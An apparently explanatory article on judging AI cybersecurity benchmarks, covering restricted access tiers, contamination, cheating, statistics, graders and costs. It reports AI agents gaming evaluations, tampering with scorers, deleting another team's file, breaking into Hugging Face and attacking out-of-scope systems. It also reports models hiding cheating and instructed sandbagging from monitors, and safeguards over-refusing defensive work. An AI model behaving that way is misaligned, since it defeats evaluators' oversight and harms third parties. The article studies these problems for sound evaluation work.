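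Anthropic first limited its Mythos models to selected organisations. It added the public Fable models in June, as Poireault reported in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic announced three access tiers in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all including Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and later models. In the announcement, it acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work" and that it is still trying to reduce false alarms in secure coding.

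A Korean developer forum's summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), lists the program's tiers as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter checks. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, but only organisations can get Red Team Access, which penetration testing requires. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data, which for evaluators includes any private test tasks they send. Defense Access users must stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, and many automated harnesses rely on them.

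Opus 5.5 has two CyberBench scores, and the higher one is labelled with the programme's initials, CVP. Access therefore added 19 points on that test, far more than the gap between the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September for governments and trusted partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also lists healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the priority defenders. Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these users received Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails. A score for "Gemini 4 Argon" could therefore come from either the unrestricted model or the public one.

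### Capability tests and product tests

Testing a model with its safeguards off measures its capability. Governments need to know this because safeguards can fail, and approved security teams need to know it because they will use the model without them. Testing the public product measures how useful the model will be to an ordinary buyer. GPT-5.5 produced 120 exploits with safeguards off but none with filters on, so the public product would be of little use to a buyer who wants exploits, even though the model can write them.

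A less capable model may suit a buyer better if it refuses fewer security questions. Veiseh calls GPT-6 Astra the strongest cyber model yet released, but notes that the older GPT-5.6 Sol still answers security questions that the public version of Astra refuses. Veiseh runs MindFort, which sells a penetration-testing product and recommends it as an alternative to Daybreak, so the company benefits if readers find the public models too restrictive. However, OpenAI also describes the restriction, so its existence isn't in doubt. A team that only reviews code and patches may never notice it.

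Scores are hard to compare when one table mixes the two kinds of test. If OpenAI's model ran under Daybreak and Anthropic's on an ordinary account, the difference in scores would partly reflect the evaluator's level of access to each model. Comparisons between closed and open-weight models have a similar problem even when the evaluator has no special access. For its Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without safety filters. This is a reasonable way to simulate a determined attacker, who could do the same, but it means that only the closed models' results include the effect of a provider's filters on top of the refusals learned in training.

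Refusing harmful requests also raises a model's score on the Safety Index, but usually lowers its score on a capability benchmark. A developer that makes its model more cautious could therefore rise in one ranking and fall in the other with no change in the model's skill.

A buyer should test with the account the team will use. If the team qualifies for Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access, it makes sense to apply before running the comparison. The test should include plenty of ordinary defensive work, such as explaining an advisory or patching an overflow like the one in `read_name`, because a refusal there hinders the team more than a refusal to attack a network, which the team doesn't plan to do.

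### Who can repeat a test of a restricted model

Checking a score independently requires access to both the model and the tasks. Anyone with enough hardware can run the same version of an open-weight model without going through its provider, but the model may still refuse tasks, as GLM-5.1 did. BB Arena's result for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is still hard to check because the 100 labs are private.

Only the developer, its approved customers and any institute it invites can repeat a test on a restricted model, and approved customers can do so only if their permission covers that kind of test. For example, an individual with Anthropic's Defense Access could rerun a code-review benchmark on Mythos 5.1 but would not be permitted to run a penetration test. Even testers with the right access may be unable to reproduce a developer's figure. OpenAI used its own internal implementations of ExploitGym and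 ExploitBench for its August results, so a Daybreak customer who ran the public versions might get different scores from the same model.

Institutes depend on developers to invite them to test restricted models, and those invitations can change from one release to the next. In September, Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reported that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The system card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on the institute's work. OpenAI's Astra models have had more outside scrutiny than most restricted systems, since both the institute and Irregular have tested them on hard targets. Veiseh advised in September that OpenAI's scores be treated as a vendor's own claims until third parties could test the unrestricted model. Third parties have now tested the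 unrestricted model's general ability to attack networks, but their tests don't confirm Astra's individual scores on ExploitGym or SEC-bench Pro.

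## Keeping known answers and cheating out of the score

Refusals can make a model's score too low, but the score can also be too high if the model has memorized the test's answers or gets the points without doing the task.

### How a published flaw leaks into a test

Suppose the maintainers of `read_name` fix it in March, and an evaluator uses the old version as a test in September. By then the public patch shows the missing line, the advisory describes the flaw, and a researcher may have posted a write-up with a message that triggers it. A model trained on data gathered after March may have learned the answer from any of these, a problem researchers call contamination.

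The answer can also reach an agent during the run. The agent's copy of the project may include later history that contains the patch. According to the US standards agency NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of software repairs, found agents looking at this later history. An agent with internet access can instead search for the advisory. NIST also cites tests in which the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. The models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data that hosted many of the benchmarks.

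An evaluator can delete the repository's later history and disconnect the machine from the network, but can't delete what a model learned in training. This memory is also hard to spot in a transcript, because a model that half remembers an advisory may open the right file first, which looks like good judgement.

How much a model benefits from remembering a known flaw depends on the test. If the task is to find the flaw, a model that remembers the patch already knows the answer. ExploitBench supplies the patch, so a model benefits only if it remembers how somebody exploited the flaw.

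### Why cut-off dates distort comparisons

Models from different developers have different training data cut-off dates, so the same flaw can appear in one model's training data but not in another's.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 flaws. Model A's training cut-off is in January and model B's is in June. Maintainers disclosed 40 of the flaws between those dates and the other 60 later. Both models can solve 30% of the flaws in each group by skill alone, so B would miss 28 of the 40. If B remembers enough to solve half of those 28, it gains 14 points and scores 44% to A's 30%. Memory alone produces this gap, which is twice the one between OpenAI's and xAI's best models on CyberBench. Newer models usually have later cut-offs, so contamination can also exaggerate the progress from one release to the next.

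A model's training data may include flaws whose advisories came out after its published cut-off date. Maintainers of open-source software often put a fix in the public repository before they publish the advisory, so the evaluator should date each flaw by its earliest public trace. Model developers may also add newer material in later stages of training, so it is safer to leave a margin of a few months between the cut-off and that date.

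### What each remedy costs

An evaluator can limit the test to flaws disclosed after the latest training cut-off among the models being compared. This rules out most memorized answers, but it leaves few flaws to use, and the set goes out of date as soon as a developer releases a model with a later cut-off.

Private test items stay useful for longer. SRE-Bench, for example, has 262 compiled programs that agents must analyse without the source code, all built from 19 private programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% in a single attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.9%. New private programs take a lot of work to write, which is presumably why there are only 19. A model that understands one version of a program will probably do well on the others, so the effective sample is smaller than 262. Outsiders also can't check private items, as with BB Arena's labs, and anyone who tests a closed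 model through its developer's service has to send the items to that developer.

When a benchmark is renewed regularly, as N-Day-Bench is, the evaluator has to rerun the older models on every new set to keep the scores comparable. This is possible only if their developers still offer them.

An evaluator can also alter the code, for example by renaming everything in `read_name`, enlarging the space for the name and moving the length to another part of the message. A memorised message would no longer work, but finding the flaw would take much the same reasoning and be about as hard. A much lower score on the altered version than on the original is therefore good evidence that the model relied on memory. Someone has to check that the altered program still works and has no additional flaws, and a model may still recognise the general pattern.

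Unknown flaws give the strongest protection, because nobody has published an answer. In OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench, 21 of the 22 challenges use flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Nobody else can check this result yet, because OpenAI is withholding the names of the software while it discloses the flaws. Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest network, also has no set answer to leak. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers planted no route through it.

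When models search real software for unknown flaws, the maintainers have to confirm each finding, which can take weeks. Nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so the evaluator can't calculate recall. Once the maintainers publish a fix, the flaw is no longer safe to use in later tests.

### OpenAI's check on ExploitBench

OpenAI suspected that contamination had raised its own scores on the public ExploitBench. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, with a 2024 CVE, and exploited that one to run its own code. Astra's perfect score implies that the task counted as a full success.

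OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 high-severity flaws in the same engine, all disclosed after Astra's cut-off.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Public ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| Flaws from June to August 2026, 20 flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |

OpenAI reports 5.5% for Sol on the newer flaws in its main results table. In a footnote, it attributes that figure to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for Sol at similar settings when the model hit fewer limits. The higher figure is fairer to Sol, but OpenAI gives no second figure for Astra, so the two models may not have run under the same conditions.

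Memorized answers could explain some of the drop from the first row to the second, but the two tests also use different scoring. The newer test measures only how often a model ran its own code, while Sol's 78.5% includes partial credit.

The public score also counts anything a model managed in any of five attempts, so Astra needed only one success per flaw to reach 100%. Its 39.0% looks like an average over separate attempts, because a single pass or fail for each of 20 flaws would give a multiple of 5%. If Astra had a 39% chance on each attempt at every newer flaw, the share of flaws it would exploit at least once in five attempts would be

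$$1 - (1 - 0.39)^5 \approx 0.92$$

In that case, the scoring rule would account for most of the drop. At the other extreme, if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, extra attempts would leave its score at 39%. The true effect is probably somewhere in between.

The newer flaws may also be harder. The newer test includes official Chrome releases, while the public one uses only the browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI says some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%.

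To separate memory from difficulty, an evaluator could choose flaws in the same way from each month before and after a model's training cut-off, then score them all by the same rule. If memory is helping, the model's score should drop suddenly at its cut-off, and models with different cut-offs should drop in different months. If the newer flaws are harder, every model should do worse on the same months. One browser engine may not have enough serious flaws for this, so the evaluator would probably need several products.

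The newer test is better evidence for comparing the two models. OpenAI chose flaws from after Astra's training cut-off, and Sol is the older model, so neither is likely to have seen the answers in training. Astra led Sol by 27.5 points. Astra also did better on Sandbox Bench, which uses unknown flaws.

### Success by a route the test did not intend

During the test on newer flaws, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits. An evaluator measuring how dangerous a model is might welcome this, but one testing whether it can exploit the assigned flaw would have to discount it. NIST therefore defines cheating in an evaluation by the evaluator's intent. A solution the evaluator didn't intend can make the score misleading even if the prompt didn't forbid it, and it makes comparisons unfair to models that keep closer to the intended task.

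AISI, the UK institute, found that all five models it examined for cheating in security tests tried to cheat. Models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software for answers. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

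The effect on scores can be much larger than one would expect from these rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag tasks for the security company Dreadnode. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times as high as their scores without cheating.

Cheating was easy because the agents had web search, the tasks came from public competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and the basic prompt didn't forbid looking up solutions. The searches made the pass rate useless as a measure of hacking skill, whether or not a permitted search counts as cheating. Even the 26.1% may be too high, since the audit couldn't detect solutions that a model had memorized in training.

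### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of newer models in December 2026. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 private scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

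The middle column below gives the share of runs in which each model cheated. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The right-hand column is calculated for an imaginary benchmark on which every model can honestly solve 40% of the tasks. It assumes that each model cheats at its Gray Swan rate on the rest, and that the grader accepts half of the cheats.

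| Model | Runs with cheating | Score on the imaginary benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 40.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 42.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 58.8% |

In general, if *s* is the share of tasks that a model honestly solves, *c* its cheating rate on the rest and *g* the share of cheats that the grader accepts, then

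$$\text{score} = s + (1 - s)\,c\,g$$

With this grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash would lead GPT-6.2 Astra by nearly 19 points without being any better at the task. It would also beat a model that solved 55% without cheating. If the grader accepted no cheats, all five models would score 40%.

Cheating rates on real benchmarks won't match these exactly. Gray Swan's scenarios are everyday jobs rather than security tests, and some of the behaviour it counts, such as deleting another team's file, might earn no points on other benchmarks. Rates also vary between models from the same developer, so a buyer needs the rate for the exact model. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, cheated in 18.6% of runs, a rate between those of Neon and 3.8 Flash.

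A few scenarios could explain the gap between Astra and Fable, because a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds four points to its rate, but the gap between the bottom two models and the other three is too large for that. Gray Swan has also worked with OpenAI on tests of how well Astra resists malicious instructions. That connection is relevant to buyers when OpenAI's model comes first, though it wouldn't explain why Anthropic's models also did well.

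### Making a grader harder to fool

Some defences should be built into the check. ExploitGym generates a new flag for every run, so a model can't pass by remembering or guessing one. Its judge also has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro didn't trace crashes to their causes accurately enough, so OpenAI added an agent that reviews each run and checks whether repairing the intended files would stop the proof of concept.

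Small details can give an answer away too. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some versions of a model worked out that there was only one because a setting on the test machine had "single_true" in its name.

Isolation keeps agents away from answers and from other people's systems. OpenAI ran its Astra tests on an updated, offline version of ExploitGym that doesn't let agents install software. This version has 869 tasks instead of the original study's 898, which is another reason not to compare OpenAI's scores directly with the academic ones. But a real analyst would look things up and install tools, so an offline test measures a somewhat different job.

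Isolation can also fail. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model wrote code that contacted internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

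The runs should also be isolated from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most copied the cheat even when the record showed it as rejected. If agents in a benchmark share notes or memory, one cheat can therefore spread to many runs, and repeating the test no longer gives independent results.

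Forbidding cheating reduces it but isn't enough to prevent it. In Kouremetis's test, the share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. A clear rule worked better in an AISI test that Gooding describes. GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the prompt didn't specify whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the prompt prohibited it.

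The evaluator still has to read the transcripts. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, so the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and the addresses it contacted are better evidence. Kouremetis had a model review all 1,518 transcripts, which averaged about 111 messages each, then ran a program to look for signs that the reviewing model had missed. Disagreements went back to that model, and a person settled the ones that remained. An evaluator with less time could read every success and a sample of the failures.

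Evaluators can also plant a shortcut and record which models take it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to command-line tasks, so that software can identify cheating without a human or model judge. OpenAI hid a second flag in the surrounding test system for some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. However, this method detects only cheating that uses the planted shortcut, and OpenAI acknowledges that its result is limited evidence about other situations.

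When an evaluator finds that a model cheated, the attempt should count as a failure. Rerunning the task until the model doesn't cheat would give it more attempts than the other models. Reporting both the raw pass rate and the honest solve rate, as Kouremetis does, lets readers see how much cheating changed the result.

### Models that recognise a test

Many test environments don't look like real work, and models often notice. Gooding reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at "xhigh" effort and 50.6% at "max". The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness, according to its system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

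A capture-the-flag task is obviously a puzzle, so noticing this probably has little effect on whether a model can solve it. Recognising a particular benchmark matters more, because the model may then recall published solutions or look for the grader.

Cheating rates are also harder to trust when a model suspects it is being tested, because it might behave better than usual. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, both for this reason and because Apollo had only three days for testing. A model might also behave worse if it suspects a test. Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation, and it may have attacked the software projects because it thought they weren't real.

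A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this and hide it, monitors that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases on one benchmark and none on another. An evaluator who gets a surprisingly low score therefore can't rule out deliberate underperformance just by reading the model's reasoning. Astra was following instructions, so this result doesn't show that it would underperform on its own.

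A buyer's private test set can avoid some of these problems. Recent patches to the buyer's own software are less likely to be in any model's training data, especially if the code isn't public. The buyer can also present each case as an ordinary review request, in the usual tool and without words such as "benchmark" or "challenge", which leaves fewer signs that the case is a test.

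## From runs to a ranking

Even if every model ran under the same conditions and none of them cheated, a second test could rank them differently. The evaluator chose a limited set of tasks, and an agent may fail a task in one run and solve it in another.

### The standard error of a score

If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

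A score's standard error is roughly how far the score would typically move if the evaluator drew the same number of new tasks of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing it beside every score. For two separately tested models, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Chance could easily explain a difference smaller than about two of its standard errors.

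| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB Arena: Claude Opus 5 (22 of 100) and Grok 4.6 (21) | 1 point | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| BB Arena: Claude Opus 5 (22 of 100) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12) | 10 points | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| CyberGym: GPT-5.6 Sol (84.5% of 1,507) and Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%) | 0.7 points | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The first and third rows give no reason to prefer either model. The second is borderline, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 20 points. Further down the BB Arena table, the fifth-place model solved 12 labs and the fifteenth-place model solved 7. That gap is only 1.2 standard errors, so the order from fifth to fifteenth means very little.

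Some large gaps in a long table are also due to luck. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% error rate would still produce nine or ten "significant" differences on average.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. With 198 tasks and one run per task, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points. Ten runs per task reduce this difference to 7.5 points. With only 100 tasks and one run per task, it rises to about 19 points. These figures are only a guide because they assume that the tasks range evenly from easy to hard and that tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

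### Comparing models task by task

The calculations above don't account for both models having attempted the same tasks. A paired comparison does, and it is usually more powerful because it removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. McNemar's test is a paired comparison for pass-or-fail results that uses only the tasks one model solved and the other didn't. If the models are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the model that solved each of those tasks.

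Here are two hypothetical ways in which model A could solve 22 of 100 tasks and model B 12:

| Solved by both | Only by A | Only by B | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 18 | 8 | 7.6% |

In the first case, A is almost certainly better at this kind of task, but in the second, the evidence for this is weak. Both cases have the same totals, so you need task-by-task results to know which one you have.

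*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks in which an agent must find and repair flaws that the team planted in open-source projects. The agent gets a description of the system and its likely attackers, but isn't told what kind of flaw to look for. With four attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of tasks at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved 72.8%. That gap is 1.7 standard errors if the scores are treated as separate samples. Of the 50 tasks that only one of the two models solved, Opus solved 33 and Astra 17. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. This task-by-task comparison is stronger evidence for Opus, but the benchmark has 11 models and therefore 55 pairs, so a reader who picks out one pair after seeing the results should expect some pairs to reach 3% by chance.

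### Tasks from the same project

Both methods assume that the tasks are independent. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from 188 projects, an average of eight each, and an agent that has trouble building a project or understanding its file format may fail every task from that project. An evaluator learns less from eight failures in one project than from eight failures in different projects.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between results in the same group. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the simple one. For CyberGym, if results within a project had a correlation of 0.2 and all projects were the same size, the standard error of 1.3 points in the table above would rise to about 2.1.

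A few projects can also decide a ranking. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 compiled components of Windows, without the source code. Each model had to report every bug it could find and, for each bug, provide a program that crashes the system. GPT-6 Sol found 116 bugs and Claude Opus 5 found 56. The whole difference came from three components that read disk images, where Sol found 99 bugs and Opus found 39. Each model found a total of 17 bugs in the other nine components.

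### The same model on another day

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) ran 12 set-ups ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks to measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. Each set-up's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was set to zero.

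On a single task, results can vary much more between runs than between systems. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents, each on two open-weight models, improve the same machine-learning program 52 times. When they compared three runs of one combination with three of another, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that distinguishing the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks needs far fewer runs per task because random variation partly averages out across tasks.

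Repeating runs reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. In one of Miller's examples, running every task a second time cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of tasks. With 400 runs in total, 200 tasks run twice will usually give a more precise score than 40 tasks run ten times.

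### One attempt or several

Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Best-of-several is the same idea for any kind of score, where the evaluator keeps the highest of several runs. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *p* each time, independently, its pass@k on that task is

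$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The choice of *k* can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves the same 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the others, while model B has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A leads on pass@1, 50% to 40%. On pass@4, A still scores 50%, but B scores 87%. B would solve a given task in all four attempts less than 3% of the time, so A is a much better choice for someone who needs the same result every time.

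CWE-bench has a milder version of this swap. The last column follows from the published counts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% |

DeepSeek is 6.6 points behind Astra on one attempt but two tasks ahead on four (pass@4). Retries closed the gap, but a two-task lead is too small to show that DeepSeek overtook Astra. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) recommends accepting a change in ranking only when a paired analysis shows one model clearly ahead at a small *k* and the other clearly ahead at a larger one. CWE-bench counts refusals as failures, so a filter that blocked the same tasks every time could also explain why retries helped Astra so little.

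It is unfair to compare a model's score from several attempts with a rival's score from one. *Cyber Model Arena*, a leaderboard from the security company Wiz, takes the best of three runs on each challenge. Under that rule, a model with a 30% chance of solving each challenge would score about 66%, and would seem better than a rival that solved 50% in single attempts elsewhere. Retries matter even when every model gets them. Opus 5 ranked first on BB Arena with 22 labs solved, but no model solved more than 17 on the first attempt, so at least five of those 22 came from the retry.

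Extra attempts help a buyer only if the buyer can tell which one succeeded. A crash identifies a working proof of concept. But a buyer choosing among four different patches doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests and may choose a bad one. Choosing the run with the highest score can also mean choosing one that cheated. In the experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, only 10 of 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, but those 10 included the seven highest scores.

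### Who decides that an answer is right

A ranking also depends on the grader. There are four main kinds:

| Grader | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Software confirms a flag or a crash | Accepts a shortcut, or rejects a valid solution that its designer didn't expect |
| Answer key | A list of the files that the real patch changed | Counts a real but unlisted flaw as an error |
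| Model judge | A model reads the report and the evidence | Accepts a plausible but wrong explanation |
| Human expert | An engineer reads the report | Takes a long time, and may disagree with other experts |

Model judges agree well with people when the question is narrow. For *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge had to decide whether a finding matched a known vulnerability, and it agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. In *CheckerBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the warnings of code-checking programs and the work that went into writing the programs. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers on about 93% of 600 judgements. Chance alone would have produced 51% agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of

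$$\kappa = \frac{0.927 - 0.506}{1 - 0.506} \approx 0.85$$

Agreement is lower on the reports that strangers send to a company. The software company Elastic pays for valid reports of this kind. Its *Agents vs. agents* describes a system built on Claude that made the same decision as the company's engineers on 85% of 764 reports. High agreement alone is weak evidence of good judgement, because if four in five reports deserved rejection, a system that rejected everything would reach 80%. On an earlier sample, where agreement was 84%, the engineers had accepted only 68% of the reports that the system accepted.

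Adding more judges may not help much. In *GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Sonnet 4.6*, Prins, Wijpkema and Mazlumoglu tested how well three models checked vulnerability reports for HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes. Across 38 cases, the best model got only one more verdict right than the worst. Two or more models shared 75% of the errors, so a majority vote barely improved the results. On a separate set of reports, GPT-5.5 labelled one real flaw fabricated, then labelled it valid when the team reran the model on the same input.

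Judges can also favour their own developer's models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than other judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The effect may be smaller for vulnerability reports, especially when the judge can check them against a crash log. A judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they really are better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

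Using a second judge to avoid this bias can make scores harder to compare. In Kilo's *We Tested 6 AI Models on 3 Advanced Security Exploits*, GPT-5 scored the repairs by five other models, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored GPT-5's. GPT-5 came first, but that could be because Claude Opus 4.1 was the more generous judge. The human reviewers preferred the simpler repairs by OpenAI's o3.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol as the judge in a test that Sol won, and a grant from OpenAI supported their experiments, but they took reasonable precautions. The judge was given the crash records from a fresh replay of every report, and in a trial it rejected all 30 explanations that the team had deliberately made wrong. Claude Opus 5 reached the same majority verdicts in the trials, with one exception. When people reviewed the judge's decisions on the real reports, they overturned 1 of its 277 acceptances. An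 evaluator with less time could have a model from a second developer judge everything, then have a person check the disagreements and a random sample of the rest.

### From cost per run to cost per confirmed flaw

A model that is cheaper to run may cost more per solved task. On the attack tasks in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a full run cost $40.66 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $42.47 with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 solved more tasks, so it cost $1.16 per solved task against Luna's $1.31. Claude Fable 5 had the cheapest full run, at $1.64, but it refused every task.

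On BB Arena, each solved lab cost $41.97 with Opus 5, $19.01 with Grok 4.6 and $1.59 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That is enough information when software confirms every success. When a model searches real code, people also have to check its reports, including the false ones. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) therefore adds people's time at each stage, from checking a report to preparing the repair. With checking alone, the formula is

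$$\text{cost per confirmed flaw} = \frac{C + N h w}{F}$$

where *C* is the cost of running the model, *N* the number of reports, *h* the hours needed to check one, *w* the hourly cost of the person checking, and *F* the number of distinct flaws confirmed. Estimates of *h* vary. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) gives about 20 minutes for a scanner's warning, and Elastic gives 30 to 60 minutes for a typical outside report.

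### A purchase decision

Suppose a team that maintains Windows drivers wants to pay for one audit. Checking a report takes an engineer 45 minutes at $120 an hour, so each report adds $90 to the cost. The other figures come from Kim and colleagues.

| Model | Reports | Distinct bugs | Model cost | Model cost per bug | Cost per bug with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 19 | $208 | $11 | $125 |
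| GPT-6 Sol | 138 | 116 | $4,318 | $37 | $144 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 | $279 |
| Grok 4.7 | 42 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 | $316 |

A bug found by Sol costs more than three times as much as one found by DeepSeek before the cost of checking reports is included, but only about 15% more afterward. Including that cost also makes Opus and Grok swap places in the ranking, because 40% of Grok's reports were invalid or duplicates, compared with 14% of Opus's.

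If the team has about 100 hours for checking, Sol is the better choice. The whole audit would cost $14,370 more than with DeepSeek but find 97 more bugs. That is about $148 per extra bug, which is cheap for a flaw in a driver. If the team has only 20 hours, it can check about 26 reports from either model, and DeepSeek is the better choice because its reports are nearly as accurate and the run costs far less. DeepSeek's bugs were also more often serious. Nine of its 19 could have let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges, compared with 24 of Sol's 116.

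The choice also depends on the drivers. Outside the three components that read disk images, Sol found 17 bugs and DeepSeek found 8, so a team whose drivers handle network traffic can expect a smaller advantage from Sol. Each model ran only once on each component, but in a follow-up with three different analysis tools, Sol's totals over three runs differed by at most 21% of their average. That variation is too small to explain a gap of 116 to 19.

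The team might also run a cheap model several times. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), one run of GPT-5 mini on an image-processing library cost about $161 and reported 78% of the findings from a $900 run of GPT-5.5. Ten runs together covered 97% to 99% of each stronger model's findings. Two runs of GPT-5 mini overlapped by 79%, so most of its disagreement with GPT-5.5 could have been due to chance. But all the models started from the same list of suspicious places in the code. When DeepSeek had to search on its own in the Windows test, the last third of its budget produced only two new bugs, while Sol found 43 in the same stage. Fresh DeepSeek runs might do better than longer ones, but the team should try two or three before relying on this approach.

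### What an index hides

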